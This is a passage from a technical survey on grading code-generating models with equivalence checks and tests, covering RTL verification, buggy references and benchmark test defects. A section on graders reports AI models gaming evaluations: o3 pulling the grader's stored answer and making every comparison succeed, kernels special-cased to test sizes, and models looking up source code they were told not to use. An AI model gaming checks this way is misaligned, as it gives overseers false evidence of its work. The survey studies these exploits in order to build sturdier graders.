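The grading method can also influence which model looks best. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee et al., 2026) tested 18 models on VerilogEval and on VeriThoughts, a benchmark built around formal verification (Yubeaton, Nakkab et al., 2025). Models trained with testbench results as the reward did comparatively well on VerilogEval, but on VeriThoughts they did hardly better than ordinary coding models of similar size. Models trained on formally verified examples were among the best open models on VeriThoughts. The two benchmarks also contain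 different tasks, so the grading method may not be the only cause.

### FormalRTL: a C program as the reference

Hardware companies often write a C or C++ model of a circuit before they design it, and commercial tools can check RTL against such a model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRTL*, have language models write the RTL with the C program as the specification. Their system works in four steps:

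1. A compiler analyzes which C functions call which others, and a model writes a short specification for each function.
2. Starting with functions that call no others, a model writes an RTL module for each one. It also writes a harness that gives the C function and the module the same inputs and requires the same outputs.
3. An academic checker called hw-cbmc looks for an input on which they differ.
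4. If it finds one, another program reduces the report to the signals that disagree, and a model uses this to repair the module. It gets up to 20 attempts.

Later modules can use the earlier ones, which the checker has already verified, so the model never has to debug the whole design at once. The test cases are arithmetic circuits for 16-bit floating-point numbers and for HiFloat8, an 8-bit format for AI chips. The largest, a 16-bit adder, has about 1,130 lines of RTL.

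The top module of the adder passed on the first attempt in 65% of 20 runs, and in all 20 after repair. But it has only about 46 lines, and the modules it uses do most of the computation. The module that subtracts magnitudes passed on the first attempt in 5% of runs and after repair in 95%. The module that adds them passed in 35% at first and 85% after repair. Multiplying the final success rates, as Li and colleagues do for complete designs, gives about 81% for the adder. When they gave models the same C code as plain text and asked for the whole adder at once, no run succeeded within 30 repair attempts.

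One experiment tested the value of counterexamples on a 68-line module that normalizes numbers. With counterexamples, 95% of runs ended in a verified module, compared with 55% without them. The difference is eight runs out of 20 on a single module, so its exact size is uncertain, but it agrees with the benefit of VERT's counterexamples in Rust translation.

A circuit can be equivalent to the C program and still be inefficient. The verified HiFloat8 multiplier took up 37% more area than an engineer's version, and signals took 85% longer to pass through it. For the 16-bit multiplier, the differences were 21% and 42%. A benchmark of hardware design therefore needs separate scores for area and speed, just as optimization benchmarks have a separate score for running time.

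Li and colleagues also note that few open-source tools for checking RTL against C are actively maintained. This makes their approach harder to reproduce for anyone who can't pay for a commercial checker. Their experiments leave out designs with complicated control logic, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a processor or a network controller.

### When strict equivalence rejects a correct design

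Timing is a common cause of unfair rejections. Suppose a reference multiplier gives its result one cycle after it receives the inputs, while a candidate spreads the work over three cycles so that the clock can run faster. Both compute every product correctly, but a miter that compares the outputs in each cycle reports a difference.

If a multiplier always returns its result two cycles later than the reference, the checker can delay the reference's result by two cycles before comparing. It can also compare complete transactions, each consisting of a set of inputs and their result. FormalRTL does this by writing the required number of cycles into the harness. That number has to come from the specification, because the slower multiplier is wrong if another part of the chip reads the result after one cycle. The descriptions in LLM-FSM specify behavior cycle by cycle, and leaving a state too early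 or too late is one of the four common kinds of error.

A second cause is "don't-care" inputs, which never occur in use. A circuit that shows a decimal digit on a display may receive the digit as a four-bit number. The values 10 to 15 are possible inputs, but no digit produces them. If the reference turns the display off for these values and the candidate shows a meaningless pattern, the miter outputs 1. The grader can correct this by restricting the domain:

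**miter output AND (input ≤ 9)**

Some outputs matter only in some cycles. For example, a circuit may have a data output and a "valid" signal that is 1 when the data is ready. The comparison should then include the valid signal in every cycle, but the data only when the reference's valid signal is 1. A Verilog reference can also assign the value x, which lets the synthesis tool choose either 0 or 1. The check should then be for refinement rather than equivalence.

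Finally, the prompt may leave a decision open. A request for "a counter with a reset" doesn't specify whether the reset is synchronous, taking effect at the next clock tick, or asynchronous, taking effect immediately. A model could reasonably choose either, so a strict check might reject half of the correct answers. The result also depends on the checker's settings. Ghorab and colleagues note that their method may accept a different reset style if the two designs behave the same within its limit of 30 cycles. A benchmark can avoid the problem by stating the reset style, the delay and the initial values in the prompt.

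### Round trips between descriptions and designs

An equivalence check can also help show whether a design's description is complete. A model rebuilds the design from the description alone, and the checker compares the result with the original. If they match, the description contained enough information for that model to reproduce the behavior.

Wu and colleagues used equivalence checking to create the LLM-FSM benchmark. They generated random state machines, in which each input can move the circuit from one state to another, and had GPT-5 describe each one in English. GPT-5 then rebuilt each machine from its description and a list of its states. Yosys found 1,085 of the 1,411 rebuilt machines (77%) equivalent to the originals. The pass rate fell from 95.7% for the smallest machines to 62.4% for the largest. Discarding the failures makes it less likely that a model will fail a task because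 its prompt is missing information, but it may also remove large machines whose descriptions were correct but hard to follow.

The final benchmark has 1,000 tasks and grades models with testbenches that cover every transition between states. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best when writing RTL directly, with 95.5% on the easiest third of the tasks and 70.0% on the hardest.

*SpecLoop* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing RTL that lacks documentation. A model writes a specification, and the same model then rebuilds the RTL from that specification without seeing the original. If the equivalence checker finds a difference, the model receives the counterexample when revising the specification but never when rebuilding the RTL, because the counterexample would reveal details of the original that the specification left out.

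In one example, the original counter runs from 0 to 999 and has a synchronous reset. The model's specification described the reset as asynchronous, and the checker found a case where the rebuilt counter showed 0 and the original showed 10. The model then corrected the specification. The check covered at most ten cycles, too few for the counter to get from 0 to 999. To detect a wrong upper limit within ten cycles, the checker would have to start from other register values, as induction does.

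A mismatch can mean that the specification is wrong or ambiguous, or that the model may have misread a clear one. Chang and colleagues therefore repeat the rebuilding step before they ask for a new specification. To test the specifications, they had the stronger GPT-5 Codex rebuild designs from them and ran the VerilogEval testbenches on those designs. With counterexamples, the pass rate for specifications by DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 86.5% to 94.0%. On RTLLM, a benchmark with larger designs, it rose only from 76.7% to 80.0%.

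## When the reference is wrong: copied bugs and intended behavior

An equivalence check treats whatever the reference does as correct. But trusted programs have bugs too, and a grader has to decide whether a candidate should reproduce them.

Under bug-for-bug compatibility, the candidate must match the reference even where the reference is wrong, because somebody may depend on the mistake. Hyrum's law, formulated by the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, states that once a system has enough users, every observable behavior will have somebody depending on it, whatever the documentation promises (Nordic APIs, *What Does Hyrum's Law Mean for API Design?*). In *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, Feathers adds that users can force developers to preserve behavior the developers would rather change.

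A 2010 change to the GNU C library is an example of the law. The function memcpy copies a block of memory, and the C standard leaves the result undefined if the source and destination overlap. The old version happened to give usable results for some overlapping blocks. A faster version copied from back to front on some processors, which garbled sound in Adobe's Flash Player because the player was copying overlapping blocks. The new memcpy met the standard and the fault was in Flash, but users only noticed that an update had broken their sound. The library's developers later gave previously compiled programs a version that handles overlap.

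The opposing view is that a candidate should do what the reference was meant to do, and that a grader who demands the bug punishes the better program. *Heimdall* describes a clear case in biostacks, a Linux tool that traces disk requests. For each request, biostacks records the name of the command responsible, in an array of 16 bytes. The author wrote the size of the array's address, which is 8, instead of the size of the array, so the tool cuts off long names. Three translations would receive these grades:

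| Candidate | Long command name | Graded against the reference | Graded against the intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the bug | Cut off | Pass | Fail |
| Fixes the bug | Complete | Fail | Pass |
| Adds a bug of its own | Garbled | Fail | Fail |

The checker cannot tell the fix from the new bug, because a counterexample shows only that the two programs differ.

If a share e of a benchmark's references have bugs that the check exposes, a model that always writes the intended program scores at most 1 − e. A model that translates the reference's code can avoid this penalty by copying the bugs, but a model that works from a description can't see them and has to guess or remember what the reference does.

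A team replacing an old program can also translate it faithfully first and fix its bugs later, in separate changes. Any mismatch with the old program during the translation is then an error. But the translator has to reproduce known bugs in the new code, which is sometimes impossible. For example, in Aya, a Rust library for eBPF programs, the function that returns a command name takes no length argument, so a translation that uses it can't reproduce a bug caused by passing the wrong length.

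### Conditional equivalence in Heimdall

Heimdall attempts a compromise between the two positions. A language model translates an eBPF program from C into Rust and repairs the translation until it compiles, passes the Linux kernel's safety checks and follows a list of rules against unsafe shortcuts. The tool then runs both compiled programs symbolically and uses Z3 to search for an input on which they differ.

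The comparison covers the return value, the messages sent to other programs, and the maps, which are tables that an eBPF program can keep between runs. Heimdall proves conditional equivalence, which requires agreement only on inputs that meet its safety condition:

**if Safe(x), then out(C, x) = out(Rust, x) and map(C, x, k) = map(Rust, x, k) for every map and every key k**

Here `out` stands for the return value and the messages. `Safe(x)` is the earlier condition that kernel helper calls succeed and uninitialized memory reads as zero.

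The condition helps, for example, with bashreadline, a tool that reports the commands users type. Its C version sends an 84-byte record but fills in only the process number and the command, so after a short command the rest of the record holds leftover kernel memory. The researchers read kernel addresses from that memory, which defeats a protection that places the kernel at a random location. The Rust version is safer because it fills the record with zeros first. It passes the check because the check treats the leftover bytes in the C version as zeros too.

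To look for such bugs, a user can switch off either half of the condition. The leftover bytes then become unknowns, and Z3 reports that the two records can differ.

Heimdall proved 109 of 115 translations equivalent in this sense. It proved three more in part, and the last three exceeded its limits. The translations it proved took an average of 17.7 minutes and cost $3.04 each. The researchers also report nine bugs in the original programs:

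| Mistake in the C program | Found in | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a record never initialized | bashreadline, offcputime | Exposes leftover memory |
| Fixed-size read that continues past the end of a text | filetop, gethostlatency, slabratetop | Copies whatever follows the text |
| Size of a pointer used for the size of an array | biostacks, biosnoop | Cuts off command names |
| Return code from the wrong set | BMC | Drops network packets it should let through |
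| = written instead of == | Katran, Meta's load balancer | Overwrites a stored value instead of comparing it |

Developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of the nine bugs. The fix for the ninth, in BMC, is still awaiting review, and that project has been inactive since 2021. Katran was not among the 115 programs, and its bug was found in a separate comparison of individual functions.

The safety condition doesn't cover a bug like the one in biostacks, which affects ordinary runs. Someone has to correct the C program before Heimdall can prove a correct translation equivalent to it. The researchers did this before comparing models, so that no model would lose credit for fixing a known bug. On 51 programs, coding agents wrote 6 to 11 equivalent translations without Heimdall and 36 to 50 with its feedback, depending on the model.

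Under this condition, the proof does not cover the excluded runs. Heimdall found and fixed 137 places in the 115 programs where the C code ignored the result of a helper call, and such calls do fail in practice. If a C program handles a failed call properly and its translation doesn't, the default check will miss the error.

### Why a "bug found" verdict stops the pipeline

When Z3 finds a counterexample, a language model examines it along with both programs and decides which program is at fault. If it attributes the fault to the translation, the counterexample goes back into the repair loop, and the next version has to pass every check again. If it reports a bug in the C program, Heimdall stops the translation and refers the case to a developer.

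After a correct "bug found" verdict, further repair would be counterproductive, because making the Rust match the C would mean putting the bug back. Accepting the translation automatically would also be unsafe, because the model's verdict is unproven. A model could mistranslate the C and wrongly report the mismatch as a bug in the original, so the proof would no longer protect against translation errors. Only someone who knows what the program is for can confirm which behavior is right.

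The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the model wrongly attributes a mismatch to the translation, the repair loop may copy the reference's bug into the Rust code, which will then pass the equivalence check.

In a test on 34 programs, Heimdall reported 13 of the 16 planted bugs and raised no false alarms on the 18 correct programs. In all three misses, the Rust version had the same observable behavior as the faulty C code.

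One of the misses was a leak. The C program points to the 16-byte public part of a record but gives the size of the whole record, 32 bytes, so it also sends two private kernel addresses. Aya works out the size from the record's type, so the model had to pass either the public part or the whole record, and it passed the whole record. The translation leaks the same data as the original, and the equivalence proof is valid.

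### Faulty references in coding benchmarks

General coding benchmarks usually store a reference solution for each task and grade candidates with tests, and either the solution or the tests can be wrong. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) cites an early audit of HumanEval that found defects in 11% of its problems. Later versions are cleaner. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) uses improved versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, and excludes only two of 542 problems because their reference solutions failed the hidden tests.

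New benchmarks start with similar problems. Siddeeq and colleagues had a second researcher try to break the first 138 tasks they wrote. Seven references failed or contradicted their own tests, five had security flaws, and 28 test suites required behavior that the description didn't mention. When they regraded 1,890 stored programs after the repairs, 87 went from fail to pass and 83 from pass to fail. The average barely moved, so it hadn't revealed the grading errors, but the gap between the best and worst models doubled from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

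Programs written by experts can also contain mistakes. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) examines 50 expert-written programs with formal specifications. An earlier review had found faults in 10% of them, and the new check found nine more with ambiguous specifications or errors in the code.

Scientific code is especially vulnerable to reference errors because a wrong answer can look plausible. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had specialists rework the 65 test problems of SciCode, a benchmark of research-level programming. They found 192 defects that cause correct solutions to fail. The full list of defects includes 33 wrong reference answers and 77 conventions that the prompt left open. In one task, the last column of a computed matrix can validly have either sign, but the reference accepted only one.

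On the corrected benchmark, twelve models solved 84–98% of the subproblems, up from 45–60%. Some of the gain comes from prompts that now state the required convention. Even so, the original scores made the models look far worse at scientific programming than they are.

### Tests that accept only the original fix

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a problem, and its change must pass hidden tests. Those tests come from the developers' original fix, so they can enforce choices that only the original author made. One task is to show type hints in diagrams. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately.

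OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models did not reliably solve. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of these tasks and checked functions that the task description did not mention in another 18.8%. These rates apply to hard tasks, where faulty tests are more likely to turn up. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, with overly strict tests among the main causes.

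Aggarwal and Hu (2026) provide the newest figures for whole benchmarks in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and flagged the task when both models predicted that some reasonable correct fix would fail the tests. On tasks with known answers, the method caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

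They then had a model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 failed solutions from the 30 leading systems. This time 61% passed, and counting these as correct would raise a system's score by up to 12 points. Some of them may still be wrong, since when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the solutions that had failed those tests passed too.

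Tests this narrow also reward a model for having seen the reference. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

Making tests stricter can make the problem worse if the new tests come from the same reference. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The project's developers had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests were tied to the reference's particular behavior. The stricter comparison with faulty gold queries in text-to-SQL had the same weakness.

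### What the remedies cost

**Restricting the input domain** is the simplest remedy if the bug affects only unusual inputs. The checker needs one extra condition, as in Heimdall, but it no longer tests the program's behavior on the excluded inputs. This works better for a failed helper call than for the bug in biostacks, where the grader would have to exclude every long command name.

**Listing permitted differences** keeps those inputs in the comparison. For biostacks, a rule could require the first part of the name to match and ignore the rest. Someone has to know about the bug to write the rule, which may also let other mistakes through. This one would accept a candidate that writes garbage after the first part. A more precise rule would require the complete name, which amounts to writing a small specification by hand.

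Benchmark designers can also keep the strict test and add the missing requirement to the prompt. This is difficult because the addition must not give away the solution. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), models attempted 588 such repairs to training tasks, and only 184 passed the checks for leaks and remaining errors.

Comparing several independent references can reveal a bug before any candidate program is tested. If three references are each wrong on 10% of the tasks, and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on the same task only 2.8% of the time. However, someone has to write and maintain all three. *PROBE* (2026) recommends at least three references per problem and language for judging how close a program is to a valid solution, and it had to filter out many incorrect ones first.

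Independence is also hard to achieve, and voting cannot correct an error that all the voters share. *X-Coder* (2026) chose its reference solutions by voting and a second round of verification, but people who checked 150 tasks still found 12.7% of the solutions wrong. The expected test outputs had the same error rate, and 94% of those errors occurred because tasks that didn't specify an input and output format got tests with empty answers.

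When references disagree, the grader also needs a way to decide between them. Most programs have no published standard that could settle the disagreement, but eBPF does. Heimdall compared its model of eBPF with an existing interpreter on 43 kinds of instruction, used the standard to resolve disagreements, and found a bug in the interpreter.

Human review handles the widest range of cases and takes the most work. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks in its first audit and five examine each of 286 suspicious tasks in its second, for a total of more than 2,200 reviews. Three experts had already approved every task in SWE-bench Verified when it was created. In SciCode, 78% of the defects that lowered scores required specialist knowledge to recognize.

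Reviewing only counterexamples takes much less work, since the reviewer starts from one concrete input on which the programs differ. Reviewers should not assume that the candidate is at fault. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the graders of a new benchmark, 24 of which rejected correct work. The researchers had at first blamed the model for all but one of the 28.

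Reviewing counterexamples cannot reveal a bug that the candidate has copied from the reference. Finding such a bug requires a check that doesn't rely on the reference, such as Rust's rule that a program must initialize every field of a record before using it. The C version of bashreadline would not have compiled under that rule.

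## What a passing equivalence check can miss

Even if the reference is right and the checker accepts the candidate, the candidate may be slow, unsafe or hard to maintain, because the check covers only the behavior that the grader chose to compare. The candidate may also have passed by calling the reference or interfering with the comparison, and the checker may be wrong.

### Qualities outside the comparison

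Correct code can still be slower or use more memory than the reference. In *KernelBench-Verified*, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct GPU kernel for 98.4% of the tasks, but on average its kernels ran at 0.88 times the speed of the PyTorch originals. Its kernels also increased peak memory use in 28% of cases, which can crash a program that is already close to its memory limit.

A speed score needs a suitable baseline, because a candidate can be faster than a simple reference and still be poor. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of GPU kernels, uses its PyTorch references only to check results. It measures speed against a separate, optimized program and against an estimate of the shortest time the hardware allows. If these times are T_b and T_min, a correct kernel that takes time T scores

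**S = (T_b − T_min) / ((T − T_min) + (T_b − T_min))**

With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a minimum of 50, a kernel scores 0.5 if it takes 100 microseconds, 0.67 if it takes 75, and 1 if it takes 50.

Readability rarely affects whether a program passes an equivalence check. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents a compiled program and its documentation and asked them to rebuild the program. The tests compare only behavior, so a model can organize its code in any way. The models tended to write long functions and put everything in one file, unlike the original developers.

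Security also needs separate checks. A translation written entirely in unsafe Rust can match the C program on every valid input and still keep all its memory errors. An equivalence proof also does not cover timing leaks in cryptographic code.

### Wrappers and copies

A candidate that calls the reference and returns its result is equivalent by construction, and so is a copy of the reference's code. A better equivalence checker can't exclude them, because "equivalent" is the correct verdict, so the grader needs a separate rule to reject them.

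Requiring the candidate to be written in another language rules out a literal copy of the original program but not a wrapper around it. Rust can call C functions, so a "translation" from C to Rust could be a few lines that call the original. Such a call needs an unsafe block, which is one reason to ban unsafe code. But if the ban covers only the candidate's own files, the candidate can still use a library that makes the unsafe call, or start the original program as a separate process.

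A translation can also obey the ban without achieving its purpose. For example, the Rust code that VERT generates through WebAssembly keeps the C program's memory in one large array, so a write past the end of a C array can overwrite other data in the large array without breaking any of Rust's rules.

ProgramBench is designed to prevent copying. The agent can run the reference but not read its file, and it has no access to the source code or the internet. Yang and colleagues also tested four models with internet access but told them not to cheat. Nine language-model judges then checked each run for wrappers and source-code lookups. For the three stronger models, a majority of the judges flagged 20–36% of the tasks, mostly for looking up the source. The judges disagreed on 40–57% of these models' tasks, so the rates are uncertain.

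Yang and colleagues also tried requiring a different programming language from the original's, to stop models from reproducing code memorized in training. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models. This rule can't exclude memorization completely, since a model can translate memorized code. *MirrorCode*, a similar benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, keeps some tests hidden so that a candidate can't pass by storing the expected outputs. Most of its programs are public, though, and models have probably seen their source code. Models also rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorized, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the results.

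A speed requirement excludes a plain wrapper, which can't be faster than the program it calls, but it doesn't exclude a wrapper that runs the same code with faster settings. PyTorch's TF32 option speeds up matrix multiplication on recent GPUs but slightly reduces precision, and the original KernelBench left it off. A candidate could therefore turn it on, call the same library PyTorch uses, and appear much faster. *KernelBench-Verified* turns the option on for the reference too. Together with stricter tests, this reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88.

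Some graders require the candidate to contain its own kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes solutions that call the original operator and then pass its result through a kernel that only copies it. Other solutions define a kernel but never run it. *CANN Bench* (2026) therefore gives credit for speed only if the evaluator can attribute the measured time to the candidate's own kernel.

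### Candidates that exploit the grader

A test harness, which runs the programs and compares their outputs, often runs the candidate in the same process as the comparison. The candidate may then be able to access the reference's results, the clock and the comparison function.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that it said could make GPU code 10 to 100 times as fast, but outsiders could not confirm the speedups. As *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports, the company then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. In a later paper from the same company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured an average speedup of 3.13 on KernelBench, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded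 the tasks that had exploitable flaws. In their own benchmark, they test each kernel with several input configurations and starting states.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a flaw that let a kernel pass without computing anything. The harness read the candidate's output from the same region of memory as the reference's, so if the candidate wrote nothing there, the harness compared the reference's answer with itself. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) report that the developers of Kevin, a model trained to write GPU code, changed their harness to run the candidate before the reference.

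METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported more deliberate exploits in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Asked to write a fast kernel, OpenAI's o3 instead wrote a program that searched the running grader for the answer the grader had already computed and returned it. The program also disabled a step needed for accurate timing. In another run, o3 changed the equality test so that every comparison succeeded. METR asked o3 ten times whether the first plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect.

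Such exploits were more than 43 times as common on tasks where o3 could see the whole scoring function as on another set where it usually could not. The two sets also differed in difficulty, which may explain some of the gap, but keeping the scoring code out of the candidate's reach is an easy precaution.

Other candidates exploit the choice of inputs. KernelBench's test inputs contained no negative numbers, the only ones that ReLU changes. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the exact size used in the test. This gave an apparent 374-fold speedup. For any other size the kernel computed ReLU correctly, so varying the size would not have exposed it. *KernelBench-Verified* keeps the size and adds hidden tests with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negated inputs caught most of the kernels that failed.

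*SOL-ExecBench* describes several more exploits and the changes its developers made:

| What the candidate did | Change to the grader |
|---|---|
| Stored its first result and returned it during the timed runs | Each run gets a fresh copy of the inputs at a new memory address |
| Did the work where the timer couldn't measure it | The grader bans parallel streams of GPU work and waits for hidden work to finish |
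| Returned an object that computes its value only when compared | The grader accepts only ordinary, fully computed arrays |
| Replaced the timing functions | The grader checks that these functions are still the originals |

Banning parallel streams excludes some legitimate optimizations along with the exploits. The defenses also require extra review. A language model checks every submission for exploits that the fixed rules miss, and a person checks any program that might become a new speed baseline.

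A simpler check is to compare a kernel's running time with the hardware's physical limits. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second in the 16-bit format used, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. The Stanford lab advises that if a kernel appears faster than this, something is wrong with the result.

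A grader can also test the candidate in the setting where people will use it. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel into a complete AI framework and measures the accuracy and response time of the model that runs on it. This leaves fewer ways to gain from exploiting a small test harness, but it takes more work to set up.

When a monitor finds an exploit, METR recommends fixing the scoring code instead of penalizing the model. A penalty could teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

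### The trusted computing base

Checkers that analyze code avoid the timing and caching exploits, but their verdicts depend on other software. For two of the checkers described earlier, the trusted computing base includes these parts:

| Role | Alive2 (solver) | R2C2 (proof assistant) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the programs | Compilers to LLVM IR, LLVM's parser | Compilers to LLVM IR, translation into Rocq |
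| Defining what the code does | Model of LLVM IR and library functions | Model of LLVM IR and library functions |
| Stating the requirement | Code that turns refinement into solver queries | Generated theorem, pairing of C and Rust data |
| Deciding the result | Z3 | Rocq's kernel |

Neither checker covers the later compilation from LLVM IR to machine code, so a compiler bug could still make the finished program wrong.

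Checking the machine code directly removes that dependency but can require new assumptions. Rose and Bansal's validator, which compares C functions with machine code, assumes that the machine code never runs out of stack space (the memory that holds local variables). The validator needs this assumption to validate ordinary compilations, but it could then accept machine code that uses far more stack space than necessary and crashes in practice.

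Solvers, proof checkers and test harnesses have all had errors. Alive2's developers found bugs that could make Z3 give wrong answers, and Kang and colleagues nearly gave their proof checker a false rule about LLVM. In a documented case of a wrong verdict, KernelBench's harness passed empty kernels that a correct comparison on the same inputs would have rejected.

Test harnesses also have a trusted computing base, which includes the memory allocator, the clock and the comparison function. Running the candidate in a separate process, as *SOL-ExecBench* does, protects later evaluations from any changes the candidate makes. To protect the current verdict as well, the grader should compare the results in a process that the candidate can't modify.

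### Verified code with weak specifications

A program can pass formal verification and still do the wrong thing if its specification is too weak. This is a particular risk when a language model writes both. In *SKILLFORGE*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) have GPT-5.5 write programs and specifications in Dafny from English descriptions. If Dafny's verifier rejects a program, the system classifies the error and uses a matching repair prompt, such as one asking for a missing loop invariant. It tries up to five times.

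One of their examples is a function that computes the absolute value of an integer. A competing tool failed on this function because it could not add the postcondition "result ≥ 0". But a function that always returns 0 also satisfies that postcondition. Comparison with a reference would expose the mistake, because the reference returns 3 for −3 rather than 0.

After a program passes the verifier, SkillForge compares it with a reference in three stages:

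1. The two programs must have the same input and output types and be the same kind of Dafny construct, such as a function or a method.
2. Their preconditions must be logically equivalent, and so must their postconditions.
3. They must return the same result for every input that satisfies the precondition.

SkillForge writes the second and third requirements as Dafny lemmas for the verifier to prove. Of 178 programs, 163 (91.6%) passed the first verification and 154 (86.5%) were also equivalent to the reference, so about one in 18 verified programs failed the comparison. For the ten other methods tested, the gap between the two rates was 5.7 to 8.4 percentage points.

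Some of the nine programs that failed the comparison may be correct. Dafny may have failed to prove a true lemma, or the candidate's postcondition may have been more complete than the reference's, which the second stage rejects. The second possibility could matter here because 86 of the 178 tasks came from DafnyBench, an older collection in which, according to *VeriEquivBench*, only 43% of programs have specifications that fully determine what the code returns.

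*VeriEquivBench* measures this without a reference, by comparing each program with its own specification in both directions:

**for every valid input x and every value y: y satisfies the postcondition exactly when y = program(x)**

Ordinary verification proves that the program's result satisfies the postcondition. For the other direction, Dafny has to prove that no other value does. Suppose a program returns the larger of a and b, and its postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. For a = 1 and b = 2, the program returns 2, but 5 also satisfies the postcondition, so the program and postcondition fail the check. Requiring the result to be at least b as well would still allow 5, so the postcondition also has to require that the result be a or b.

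This test is too strict when a task allows several answers, because a specification that rightly permits all of them fails.

A program and its specification can also agree on the wrong task. If a model is asked for the larger of two numbers but writes a program and a complete specification for the smaller, the pair passes. Of three 2025 models tested on new algorithm problems, GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, at 2.65%, and its passing programs were often simplified versions that didn't do what the problem asked. *VeriEquivBench* therefore adds a second step, in which one model translates the specification back into English and another compares it with the original request. That step depends on a model's judgment, whereas comparing the program with a correct reference would reveal the error on any input where the two numbers differ.
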